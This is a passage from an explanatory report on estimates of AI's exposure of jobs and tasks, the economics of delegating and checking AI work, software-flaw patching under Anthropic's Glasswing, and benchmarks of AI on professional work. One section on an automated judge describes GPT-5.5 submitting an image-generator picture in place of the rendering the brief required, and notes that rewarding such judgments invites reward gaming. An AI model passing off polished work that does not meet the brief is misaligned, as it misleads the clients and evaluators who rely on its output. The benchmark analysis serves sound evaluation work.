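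Seven open models rated 18,796 O*NET tasks. They had to split each task into two to five parts and classify it by the part that takes up most of the time, so that a task doesn't count as exposed just because AI can speed up a minor part of it. Mouchel and colleagues also adjusted one version of their index to match records of how people use Anthropic's Claude.

Mouchel and colleagues found that the comparison with 2023 depends mostly on how much credit E2 tasks get. With half credit, the adjusted index gives fewer exposed workers than Eloundou and colleagues found, but with no credit it gives more. They argue that no data can settle the right amount, because it depends on how much software that hasn't been built should count today. Under the 2026 rubric, the clinic manager's exposure could be anywhere from 40% to 60% depending on the credit chosen, which a single figure wouldn't show.

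### What is worth automating

Even if AI could do a task, paying a person may still be cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that did this could save about $14,000 a year. In the main version of their model, a custom system costs $1.77 million to build and $243,000 a year to maintain, not counting data and computing. The savings from about 17 such bakeries would cover only the maintenance.

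The team worked through the O*NET tasks by hand and found 420 that computer vision might do. They surveyed people familiar with each task about how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated what a system of that accuracy would cost and compared it with the pay it would replace, for firms of different sizes.

Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in US non-farm businesses. Those that were cheaper to automate than to leave to workers accounted for 0.4%, or 23% of the pay for vision tasks. The shares were much larger when counted by jobs, with 36% of jobs having at least one vision task and 8% having at least one worth automating.

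The 23% applies to a firm that builds its own system at the costs of the time. If data and computing were free and a small engineering team were enough, the share would rise to 49%. If one system could serve every firm in the country that needed it, it would be 88%. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that vendors would reach that scale soon, because products have to suit many different firms and selling to each of them is expensive.

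These cost estimates now look too high for many tasks. The engineering estimate came from one case study, and the computing estimate was based on a type of vision model from 2014. General-purpose models can now interpret many images without special training, which removes part of the development cost. A manufacturer that needs a model to recognise its own unusual parts may still have to pay to customise one.

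The original model also assumed that a system must match a competent worker before a firm will use it. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, dropped this assumption and let firms automate part of a task. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm may do best to stop at good accuracy and pay people to handle the rest. They estimate that, for firms acting alone, about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating, mostly through partial automation. They too find that the share rises sharply when many firms use the same system. The models differ in several ways, so the drop from 23% to 11% does not mean that automation became less attractive after 2024.

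### Acemoglu's 0.7%

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses exposure ratings to estimate how much AI would raise US productivity over ten years. Its formula, a version of Hulten's theorem, multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving in the affected tasks.

To estimate the affected share, he started with the tasks identified by Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, which cover about 20% of the economy when weighted by value. He multiplied this by the 23% from Svanberg and colleagues to get 4.6%. To estimate the saving, he averaged two experiments in which AI reduced labour costs by 14% and 40%, which gives 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the affected work, so the total saving on that work is about 14.4%. Multiplying the affected share by the saving gives 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, a productivity increase of about 0.7% over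 the decade.

The arithmetic is right, but the 23% is a weak input. Acemoglu treats it as the share of exposed tasks that firms will automate within ten years, whereas Svanberg and colleagues calculated it at current costs. It also applies to custom-built vision systems, and most of the tasks in the 20% involve language. The clinic manager could start drafting emails with a subscription, without anyone spending $1.77 million. Changing only this input gives very different results:

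| Share of exposed work worth automating | Where the share comes from | Affected share of the economy | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Li and colleagues, firms acting alone | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 23% | Svanberg and colleagues, firms acting alone | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| 49% | Svanberg and colleagues, minimal costs | 9.8% | 1.4% |
| 88% | Svanberg and colleagues, one system nationwide | 17.6% | 2.5% |

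The savings in the experiments are also dated because participants used early AI assistants. Agents that complete whole tasks could save more.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the calculation omits the most important ways AI could affect growth, above all by speeding up research. The formula covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. This omission is harder to defend now that models can solve research-level mathematics problems. The 0.7% is best read as an estimate of the savings from using early language models in existing work if firms adopted them slowly, and it is probably too low for the systems of 2026.

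### Newer estimates, and physical work

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) weights exposure by wages. It matched more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills that 151 million US workers use, and found that AI could perform skills worth 11.7% of wages, mainly in administration, finance and professional services. Exposure in computing and technology, where AI adoption is already visible, amounted to 2.2% of wages.

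The index counts a skill as automatable if AI has performed it in at least one context, even if the same tool would fail in others. Chopra and colleagues state that the index does not predict job losses.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, estimates in *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* (2025) that a quarter of jobs worldwide have some exposure to generative AI, and it expects most of them to change rather than disappear. *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) places only 3.3% of workers in the highest of its four exposure classes. The index draws on Polish labour data, worker surveys and expert reviews, so its global figure assumes that jobs elsewhere are fairly similar to Polish jobs with the same title.

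Physical work is mostly missing from these estimates. Chopra and colleagues leave out robots, and the Eloundou rubric rates tasks done mainly by hand E0 (no exposure). Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) try to fill this gap in *How exposed is work to robotics?* They list 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and moving over terrain, and use a language model to score how closely each one relates to the 52 human abilities in O*NET, such as finger dexterity. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities closely related to what robots are meant to do.

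Pile-driver operators rank first among 774 occupations, and foreign-language lecturers rank last. Five of the top twenty, including pile-driver operators, were among the 34 occupations in which Eloundou and colleagues found no tasks exposed to language models, so a job without that exposure is not necessarily safe from machines.

The robotics index only ranks occupations. A score of 2 means that an occupation is two standard deviations above the average, and doesn't measure how much of the work robots could do. Sartor and colleagues ignore what current robots can do and what they cost, and describe the result as an upper bound. Hand sewers rank third, although cloth is still among the harder things for a robot to handle. Sartor and colleagues also mention a parallel index that is closer to present capability, for which Legate-Yang and Massenkoff rate whether robots demonstrated so far can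 do each physical task.

| Estimate | Date | Result | What it counts | Out of | Assumed technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | 2023 | 47–56% | Tasks that AI could make at least twice as fast | All O*NET tasks | Language models of early 2023 and software built on them |
| Svanberg and colleagues | 2024 | 0.4% | Pay for vision tasks that are cheaper to automate | All US non-farm business pay | Computer vision built by each firm |
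| ILO | May 2025 | 25% | Jobs with some exposure | Jobs worldwide | Generative AI |
| Chopra and colleagues | October 2025 | 11.7% | Wage value of skills AI can perform | All US wages | Existing digital tools, no robots |
| Li and colleagues | March 2026 | 11% | Pay worth automating, mostly in part | US pay for vision tasks | Computer vision built by each firm |
| Sartor and colleagues | October 2026 | Ranking only | Match between robot capabilities and the abilities a job needs | 774 US occupations | Future robots that adapt to new tasks and places |
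| Mouchel and colleagues | November 2026 | Depends on the credit for E2 | Working time in tasks that AI could make at least twice as fast | Working time in each occupation | AI agents with web access and office software |

The two figures near 11% match only by coincidence, because one is a share of all US wages and the other is a share of the pay for a small group of vision tasks. None of these estimates gives a percentage for digital and physical work together. Adding a robotics figure to a software figure would not give one either, because many tasks need both robotics and software. A delivery driver, for example, plans a route, drives it and carries boxes upstairs.

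### From exposed tasks to jobs

Researchers at MIT have since had models attempt O*NET tasks and asked people to judge the results, a much stronger test than rating task descriptions. Eloundou and colleagues accept that their analysis would largely fail if jobs do not divide into tasks. A list may leave out skills nobody thinks to write down, and some tasks cannot start until others are finished.

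Some ratings also look too high for particular jobs. Mouchel and colleagues think the 2023 score of 48% for general paediatricians may be too high, since much of the job is examining children in person. Anthropic's observed exposure measure is meant to correct for this with records of actual use, but these cover only one company's products.

Losses of exposed tasks would also be hard to distinguish from normal job turnover. According to Svanberg and colleagues, about 11% of US private-sector jobs disappeared each year between 2017 and 2019, but employers created more jobs than were lost, so employment grew by an average of 1.6% a year.

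The time saved may also be too scattered for an employer to cut a job. If AI halves the time that the clinic manager spends on her three E1 tasks, she saves 2.5 hours in a 40-hour week, or one sixteenth of her job, and the clinic still needs her for the rest. A chain of sixteen such clinics would save a full working week between them, but each clinic would still need someone at the front desk when the animals arrive.

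## Why a share of tasks is not a share of a workflow

As with the clinic manager's job, the number of tasks AI can do in a workflow is a poor guide to how much time or money it saves. Even if AI does most of the steps, most of the time or cost can remain. AI can also remove most of the delay by doing one small step.

### The limit set by the remaining work

Suppose an insurance claim takes a clerk 100 minutes, and AI does 60 minutes of that work ten times as fast. That part now takes 6 minutes and the rest still takes 40, so the claim takes 46 minutes and the whole workflow is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 40 minutes would remain, so the workflow could be at most 2.5 times as fast.

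Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast.

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | Speed-up of the whole if AI is ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

When AI does 60% of the work, making it even faster barely helps, while extending it to more of the work helps a lot. The last few percent of the work matter most if the AI is very fast.

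Cost falls by less than time when the routine work is also the cheaper work, as it is for the billing clerk. If the 60 minutes of routine work cost $20 an hour and the other 40 minutes cost $60 an hour, time falls by 54% but cost falls by only 30%.

The clerk's work also changes, because the 40 minutes that AI does not touch go from 40% of the total time to 87%. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect a similar shift in digital professions, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking as AI speeds up execution.

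A small task can matter more than its length suggests if other work waits for it. Suppose the claim also needs a five-minute approval from a manager who gets to it after two days. Automating the approval would save almost no labour, but the customer would get an answer two days sooner.

### When checking pays

The 46-minute figure leaves out the time needed to check the AI's work. Let h be the minutes a person needs to do a task, c the minutes needed to instruct the AI and check its work, and p the AI's success rate. If the person redoes every failure by hand, the average time per task is c + (1 − p)h. The AI saves time only when this is less than h, which means p must be greater than c/h.

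With h = 60 and c = 15, the AI has to succeed more than 25% of the time to save time. At exactly 25%, the person spends 15 minutes checking and an average of 45 redoing failures, which adds up to the 60 minutes the task would take without the AI. At 70%, the average total falls to 33 minutes. An AI that fails often can still save time on work that is quick to check, such as a program with good automatic tests. If h is still 60 but checking a legal argument takes 45 minutes because the reader has to consult every source, the AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time.

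Demirer and colleagues instead assume that the AI tries again after each failure until it succeeds. The person then spends an average of c/p minutes, or about 21 minutes instead of 33 at a 70% success rate. The break-even success rate is still c/h. These results assume that each attempt has the same chance of success. If the AI failed because it lacks a document, it will probably fail again, and the person would do better to take over.

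Both calculations also assume that the person catches every error. Suppose the person catches only 80% of them. With a 70% success rate, 30 tasks in 100 go wrong, and the person redoes 24 and misses the other 6. The average time per task falls from 33 minutes to 29.4, so careless checking looks like a productivity gain until the missed errors cause trouble.

If each missed error adds ten hours of work later, the average time per task rises to 65.4 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand. The AI would then need a success rate of about 73% to break even, not 25%. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors people miss, but the time lost to a missed error can matter more than the time spent checking.

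People make mistakes too, so the calculation should include their mistakes both when they work alone and when they redo delegated tasks. If a person working alone makes a ten-hour mistake in 2% of tasks, doing the work by hand takes an average of 72 minutes per task. Delegating takes about 68 minutes, including mistakes in the tasks the person redoes, so it is slightly faster again.

### Why neighbouring steps are worth more than scattered ones

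A person can save more time by letting AI do several steps in a row and checking only the final result, as the data scientist in the first section did. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps a chain. The average time spent on a chain is the time for one check divided by the probability that all its steps succeed.

One of their examples has four steps, with their units of time read here as minutes. Two of the steps are hard for AI, which succeeds at each 30% of the time. A person can do each of these in 6 minutes or check it in 3.5. The other two are easier for AI, which succeeds at each 70% of the time, and a person can do each in 8 minutes or check it in 6.

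If easy and hard steps alternate, AI saves no time. Checking the AI's work on an easy step until it is right takes an average of 8.6 minutes, slightly longer than doing the step by hand, so the person does everything in 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, one check covers both and takes an average of 12.2 minutes, compared with 16 by hand. The total drops to 24.2 minutes, even though the steps are the same.

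Chaining can justify giving AI a step it usually gets wrong. In another of the paper's examples, AI succeeds only 30% of the time on a step between two it handles well. Doing that step by hand would break the chain and leave the person with a separate 25-minute step before it. Letting AI attempt all three takes an average of 15.6 minutes of human time, compared with 35.4 if each step, considered on its own, went to whichever of the person or AI is better at it.

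That result generously assumes that a failed attempt has no consequence except another check, and that four minutes spent checking the last step's output will reveal errors made anywhere in the chain. But a wrong figure fetched at the start of an analysis may look reasonable in the final report. Long chains also need high reliability at every step.

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains of consecutive AI tasks in records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, matched to O*NET tasks. The average chain was only 1.45 tasks long, though still longer than chance would produce. After allowing for differences between kinds of occupation or work, they found that a task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before or after it did.

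The study also compared workflows with the same share of exposed steps. In 525 groups of business processes whose step order practitioners had written down, AI did fewer of the steps when the exposed ones were more scattered. The study found no clear effect across O*NET occupations, but a language model had to supply the task order there, which may have hidden an effect. These correlations fit the theory but don't show that rearranging a workflow would increase AI use.

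### Redesigning the workflow

If AI is worth more when it does neighbouring steps, a firm may gain by rearranging its work instead of handing AI one task after another. Suppose a claims department asks customers for missing details at four different points. It could ask for everything at the start, let AI do the middle steps in one run, and have a clerk check the result. The tasks would be much the same as before, but the ones people do would no longer interrupt the AI.

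Better AI can therefore bring little benefit for some time and then a lot at once. Demirer and colleagues give an example with one hard step and one easy step. When the AI's success rate on the easy step rises from 87% to 92%, total time falls only from 10.6 to 10.3 minutes. When it rises from 92% to 97%, total time falls to 5.8 minutes, because the AI has also become reliable enough at the hard step for the firm to chain the two.

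Over a longer period, firms can also change who does what. Splitting work among specialists saves wages, because the employer doesn't pay an expert's rate for simple chores, but explaining the work at each handover takes time. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board because finding someone else to do it mid-lecture would cost more. AI makes broad jobs cheaper by reducing the skills they require, and narrow jobs cheaper by making handovers easier, so their economic model does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

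Reorganisation can be slow when one task is tied to many others. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied how the American company AT&T replaced telephone operators with automatic switching. Automatic switching was at first profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as the technology improved and service areas grew.

### O-rings and weak links

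Tasks can also depend on each other for quality. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which one failed step can ruin the whole product, and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to AI. In this model, output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and a worker who hands one task to a machine can spend the freed time on the others.

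Suppose a report requires research, analysis and writing, and a person does each at a quality of 0.9 out of 1. The report's quality is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. If AI does the research at only 0.8, but the person uses the extra time to raise the other two tasks to 0.97, the report's quality rises to 0.75. Using the AI improves the report even though it is worse at research than the person. If the AI did the research at 0.7, the report's quality would fall to 0.66.

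Automation can also make the remaining human work more valuable. If AI raised two of the three tasks from 0.9 to 0.99, an improvement in the third would be worth 21% more. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that exposure indices that add up tasks overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. This effect does little to protect workers once AI can do the remaining tasks too.

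Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to whole economies. They describe tasks as weak links, meaning that more of one task can only partly make up for a shortage of another. A number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far it can. When σ is below 1, even unlimited output from some tasks leaves total output finite. If σ is ½, for example, the formula for total output Y from the outputs of individual tasks is

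Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃ + …)

With ten equal tasks, making nine of them ten times as productive multiplies total output by 5.3, as in the 90% row of the speed-up table.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving, 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. They had to identify the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's research tool, and they call their numbers preliminary.

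In their simulations, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth becomes explosive around 2060, after the last weak links disappear. In this model, weak links delay the large gains but don't rule them out. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks.

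The delay might be shorter if bottlenecks attract investment. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines get better at a task as they gain data about it, and firms direct more capital to the tasks with the least data. This economy eventually becomes fully automated even though its tasks depend on each other. That seems plausible when the bottleneck is a skill a machine can learn, but more data will not remove a legal requirement for a human signature or a customer's wish to speak to a person.

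### Software flaws found faster than people can fix them

Software security shows how a bottleneck can move. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search for flaws in important software. By May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), progress was limited by how quickly people could verify, report and patch flaws, and no longer by how quickly they could find them.

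*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the security firm VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public ledger. In November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as "fixed", and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, the people who look after the affected programs. That would mean only about 4% were fixed. However, *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026) notes that Anthropic's dashboard for the same date lists 629 patched flaws, only 217 of which the ledger marks as "fixed". By that count, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

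Patching sped up, but not enough to keep pace with new reports. In May, Openwall (2026) quoted the dashboard as listing 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches. By November, reports had roughly tripled and patches had risen more than sixfold, but the number of reports without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

Checking also became a bottleneck. Anthropic (2026) lists 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those reviewed. The rest had not been reviewed in this way by anyone outside Anthropic, so they cannot be counted as known flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without that independent check, sometimes at their request. This shifted the c minutes per report in the checking inequality from Anthropic to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program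 for transferring data, found that 19 of the 34 reports he examined were not vulnerabilities, according to Poireault.

Organisations that fix their own code have moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Companies using another Anthropic tool, which can also propose fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of that speed to companies working on their own code, because they don't have to report each flaw to an outside volunteer and wait for a patch.

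## Tests of AI on professional work

Tests on professional work are meant to measure an AI system's success rate, the p in the checking calculation. Whether it is worthwhile to hand a task to AI depends on this rate. In these tests, an AI system gets a brief like one a client or manager might write, and a judge decides whether the finished work is good enough. The best scores in 2026 range from 15.8% to more than 75% across tests, so readers need to know what work a test covers and who judges it to interpret its score.

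### 240 freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made of work that clients had already paid for. It is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects came from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork, and the team kept 240 of an initial 550 projects. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. Others call for floor plans, animated adverts, music, data analysis or web applications. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The mean was 28.9 hours because some projects took much longer.

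Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time, so the figure is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears.

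At launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. About 46% of failed projects had amateurish work, and 36% had missing or unfinished parts, such as a video that stopped early.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best rate at 15.8% in July 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Earlier reports of the same update, including one on July 6 in the newsletter Import AI (2026), give 16.1% for Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the team had evaluated only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Thirty-five successes out of 218 would give 16.1%, and 38 out of 240 would give 15.8%.

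Another 240 projects of the same kind would produce a somewhat different score. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 2.4 percentage points for p = 0.158 and n = 240, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 20%. Fable 5 is probably better than Opus 4.8 at this work, but the sample is too small to establish that it is twice as good.

### More time, more software and a critic

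The newer models also had more time, better tools and larger budgets. In the first evaluations, according to Brand and Burnham, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The budget was $30. By July 2026, each agent had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs and, where a project required it, a powerful graphics processor. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, both with an added tool for clicking and typing. A separate critic agent opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it found nothing more to fix or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

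The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results but did not publish by how much. Its update also gave no results for an older model in the new set-up, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models. Extra time alone probably explains little of the rise, because the team had already extended the time limit and installed more software when it tested Claude Opus 4.5, which scored only 3.75%.

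The figure from the stronger set-up is better for a client who wants to know what AI can do now, because businesses also give agents proper software and have them revise their work. The stronger set-up is a problem only for measuring the trend.

If every attempt used the full $150, each accepted project would cost about $950 at a success rate of 15.8%, compared with an average freelance price of $633. By the earlier break-even rule, delegating an 11.5-hour project saves time only if instructing the AI and checking its work take less than 15.8% of that, or about 1.8 hours. A client could do much better by delegating only the kinds of project that AI usually gets right.

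### An automated judge that was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the team tried to replace it with an agent that opens both pieces of work in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. They set the agent's threshold so that it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, roughly the same share as human judges had, and then ran it on two newer models. Its scores for both were too high. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, 2.9 times the human judges' 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, 2.3 times their 8.33%.

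One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of rendering one from its 3D model, which was crude and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, a kind of computer work that current agents are weak at. A threshold that works for obviously poor projects can therefore fail when poor projects look polished.

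The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it can help track which model is ahead. But using its judgments as training rewards would encourage reward gaming.

### GDPval with expert judges, and GDPval-AA without them

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers more ordinary office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Professionals devised the tasks, which take people about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a quote for a prospective client, using a price list and international standards that the manager must find online. An expert in the field compares the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

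In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best result that Brand and Burnham found, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The combined 74% is the latest expert-judged score available for this report, but several generations of models have come out since. OpenAI did not include GDPval in the results it published with GPT-6 Astra in September.

A preference between two versions doesn't show whether either would be approved. The AI's version of the quote can win on layout when both contain a pricing error, or lose to a slightly clearer version when both are usable. Some tasks have also become easier over time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% are set at a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened.

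GDPval-AA is a separate version that the testing company Artificial Analysis runs on the 220 public tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro compares work from two AI models and picks the better one. The results are reported as Elo scores, a type of rating borrowed from chess, in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%. A high score means that Gemini usually prefers a model's work to that of other models. Because the comparisons include no human work, the scores don't show how often a model's work matches a professional's and can't be converted into a percentage like the 74%.

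OpenAI also has an automated grader for GDPval. According to the Center for AI Safety, the grader agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other. This is a much smaller problem than on the freelance projects, perhaps because models can inspect text and spreadsheets more easily than 3D files. But OpenAI does not treat the grader as a full substitute for experts.

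### Banking, law and other office work

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests AI agents on tasks done by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The tasks take an expert about two hours on average. In one, the agent has to work out what a company's shareholders would receive if the company became a real estate investment trust. The agent works from a folder that holds the company's documents and a spreadsheet, but also files on unrelated companies and half-finished projects, so it has to find the relevant material. A language model checks the answer against a list of required facts.

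Using an automated judge is less worrying here than on the freelance projects, because checking whether a memo states the right net present value is easier than deciding whether a client would accept a ring design. This kind of checking still doesn't cover faults that nobody put on the list.

The best score in February was 30%, for Claude Opus 4.6. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 73.5%. The margins of error are too wide to tell which is better. Mercor has also released version 1.1 of the test, so some of the rise since February may come from changes to the tasks. Brand and Burnham add that Mercor used language models to make the original tasks harder, which may have made them less typical of the professions.

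| Test | Source of tasks | Average human time | Judge | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | 29 hours | Three people | 15.8% accepted (July 2026) |
| GDPval | Written by professionals | 7 hours | Experts who don't know which work is the AI's | 74% wins or ties (February 2026) |
| GDPval-AA | Public GDPval tasks | 7 hours for the full GDPval set | Gemini 3 Pro | Ranking of models only |
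| APEX-Agents | Written by professionals | 2 hours in the original version | Language model with a list of facts | 75.5% passed (September 2026) |

More than 300 experts from over 100 institutions contributed to Agents' Last Exam, which covers 55 fields of industry. In OpenAI's September table, GPT-6 Astra leads with 59.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 55.5%. The same table gives 48.7% for Claude Fable 5, which scored 22.0% in June according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. A finished model should not improve that much in three months, so the measurement must have changed. The organisers release new tasks over time and keep separate scores with and without tasks that need licensed software. Part of the rise in the top score, from 24.0% in June to 59.3% in September, is therefore not progress.

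On AutomationBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9%. Claude Fable 5, the leader on the Remote Labor Index, scored 17.4%. OpenAI reports each model's best score across reasoning-effort settings, which favours models tested at more settings.

### 60,000 ratings by experienced workers

A study from MIT covers far more occupations than any of these tests. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had people with relevant job experience rate the work of 41 language models on 12,078 examples of tasks. They published the study in April 2026 and revised it in July. It worked like this:

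1. GPT-4 went through 18,786 tasks in O*NET and kept the 62.6% for which it thought a language model could save at least 10% of the time.
2. GPT-5 wrote short, realistic examples of each task. An example had to contain all the information needed and require only text as an answer.
3. Five of the 41 models answered each example in at most 700 words.
4. A person with at least six months in the occupation confirmed that the example was realistic, estimated how long it would take a human and rated the five answers from 1 to 9. The raters did not know that the answers came from AI.

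A rating of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits. Averaged over all models, 60% of answers reached 7, about 50% reached the quality of an average worker (8), and 27% exceeded it (9). The average includes small models and some from 2023, so it understates what good models can do. For the best models of each period, the share of usable answers on tasks that take a person 1.5 hours rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

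These percentages apply only to text-based work that a model had already screened as suitable for AI. Success rates by job family range from just under 50% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair, where the models handled only the written parts of the jobs. Multiplying 60% by the 62.6% that passed the screening would not give the share of all O*NET tasks that AI can do, because many of the tasks that passed are only partly text.

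The raters also had to imagine how a manager would judge each answer. Someone who has to send the letter or act on the advice may find faults that a person rating five answers for a survey misses. Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected to improve its quality, but the ratings are still opinions and don't show what would happen if someone used the answers.

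To see how success depends on task length, Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and positive values mean a higher one. For answers that are usable without edits, the curve is

log-odds = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(human time in minutes)

The formula appears to use minutes, because it then gives a 60% success rate for the median task of 2.75 hours, which matches the study's average. With time in hours, it would give 71%. For a one-hour task, log₁₀(60) is 1.78, so the log-odds are 0.54 and the success rate is 63%. For a ten-hour task, the log-odds are 0.27 and the success rate is 57%, only about 6 percentage points lower.

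### Three answers on task length

METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This measure is useful only if longer tasks are reliably harder. They are in METR's tests, where the success rate falls much more steeply with task length than in the MIT study.

Mertens and colleagues re-analysed data that METR had published in 2025 and found that the log-odds of success fell by 1.08 for every tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human, four times as fast as in their own study. With METR's slope, a 63% success rate on one-hour tasks would fall to 37% on ten-hour tasks, compared with 57% with the slope from their own study. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

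The gap between the METR and MIT slopes is probably not a statistical accident. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks, some of which take seconds, barely changes its slope (−0.99). Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Differences in subject matter don't fully explain it either, because the MIT slope is only −0.29 even for computer and mathematical jobs.

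The most likely explanation is that the steps in METR's tasks depend more on each other. Those tasks are mostly software and research problems with definite answers, such as finding a subtle bug. An early mistake can ruin everything after it, so errors compound as they do for a robot that copies demonstrations. A long written task may have many loosely connected parts, and a manager may accept a good plan even if one paragraph is weak. The MIT examples also include all the necessary information. If a worker would spend eight of ten hours collecting figures that the prompt already contains, the task is counted as ten hours long, but the AI only has to do the other two hours of work.

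Mixing different kinds of work can hide the effect of length altogether. Take an invented test with two kinds of project, where success falls with length in both:

| | 2-hour projects | 20-hour projects |
|---|---|---|
| Success on web applications | 60% | 40% |
| Success on music transcription | 20% | 0% |
| Share that are web applications | 25% | 75% |
| Overall success | 30% | 30% |

The Center for AI Safety notes that current models cannot do some work in the Remote Labor Index that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

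Its flat line is also less precise than it looks. With 38 successes and the spread of project lengths that Scale Labs reports, the standard error of the slope for Fable 5 would be about 0.3. The data are therefore consistent with either no slope or MIT's gentle one, but a slope as steep as METR's would very probably have shown up.

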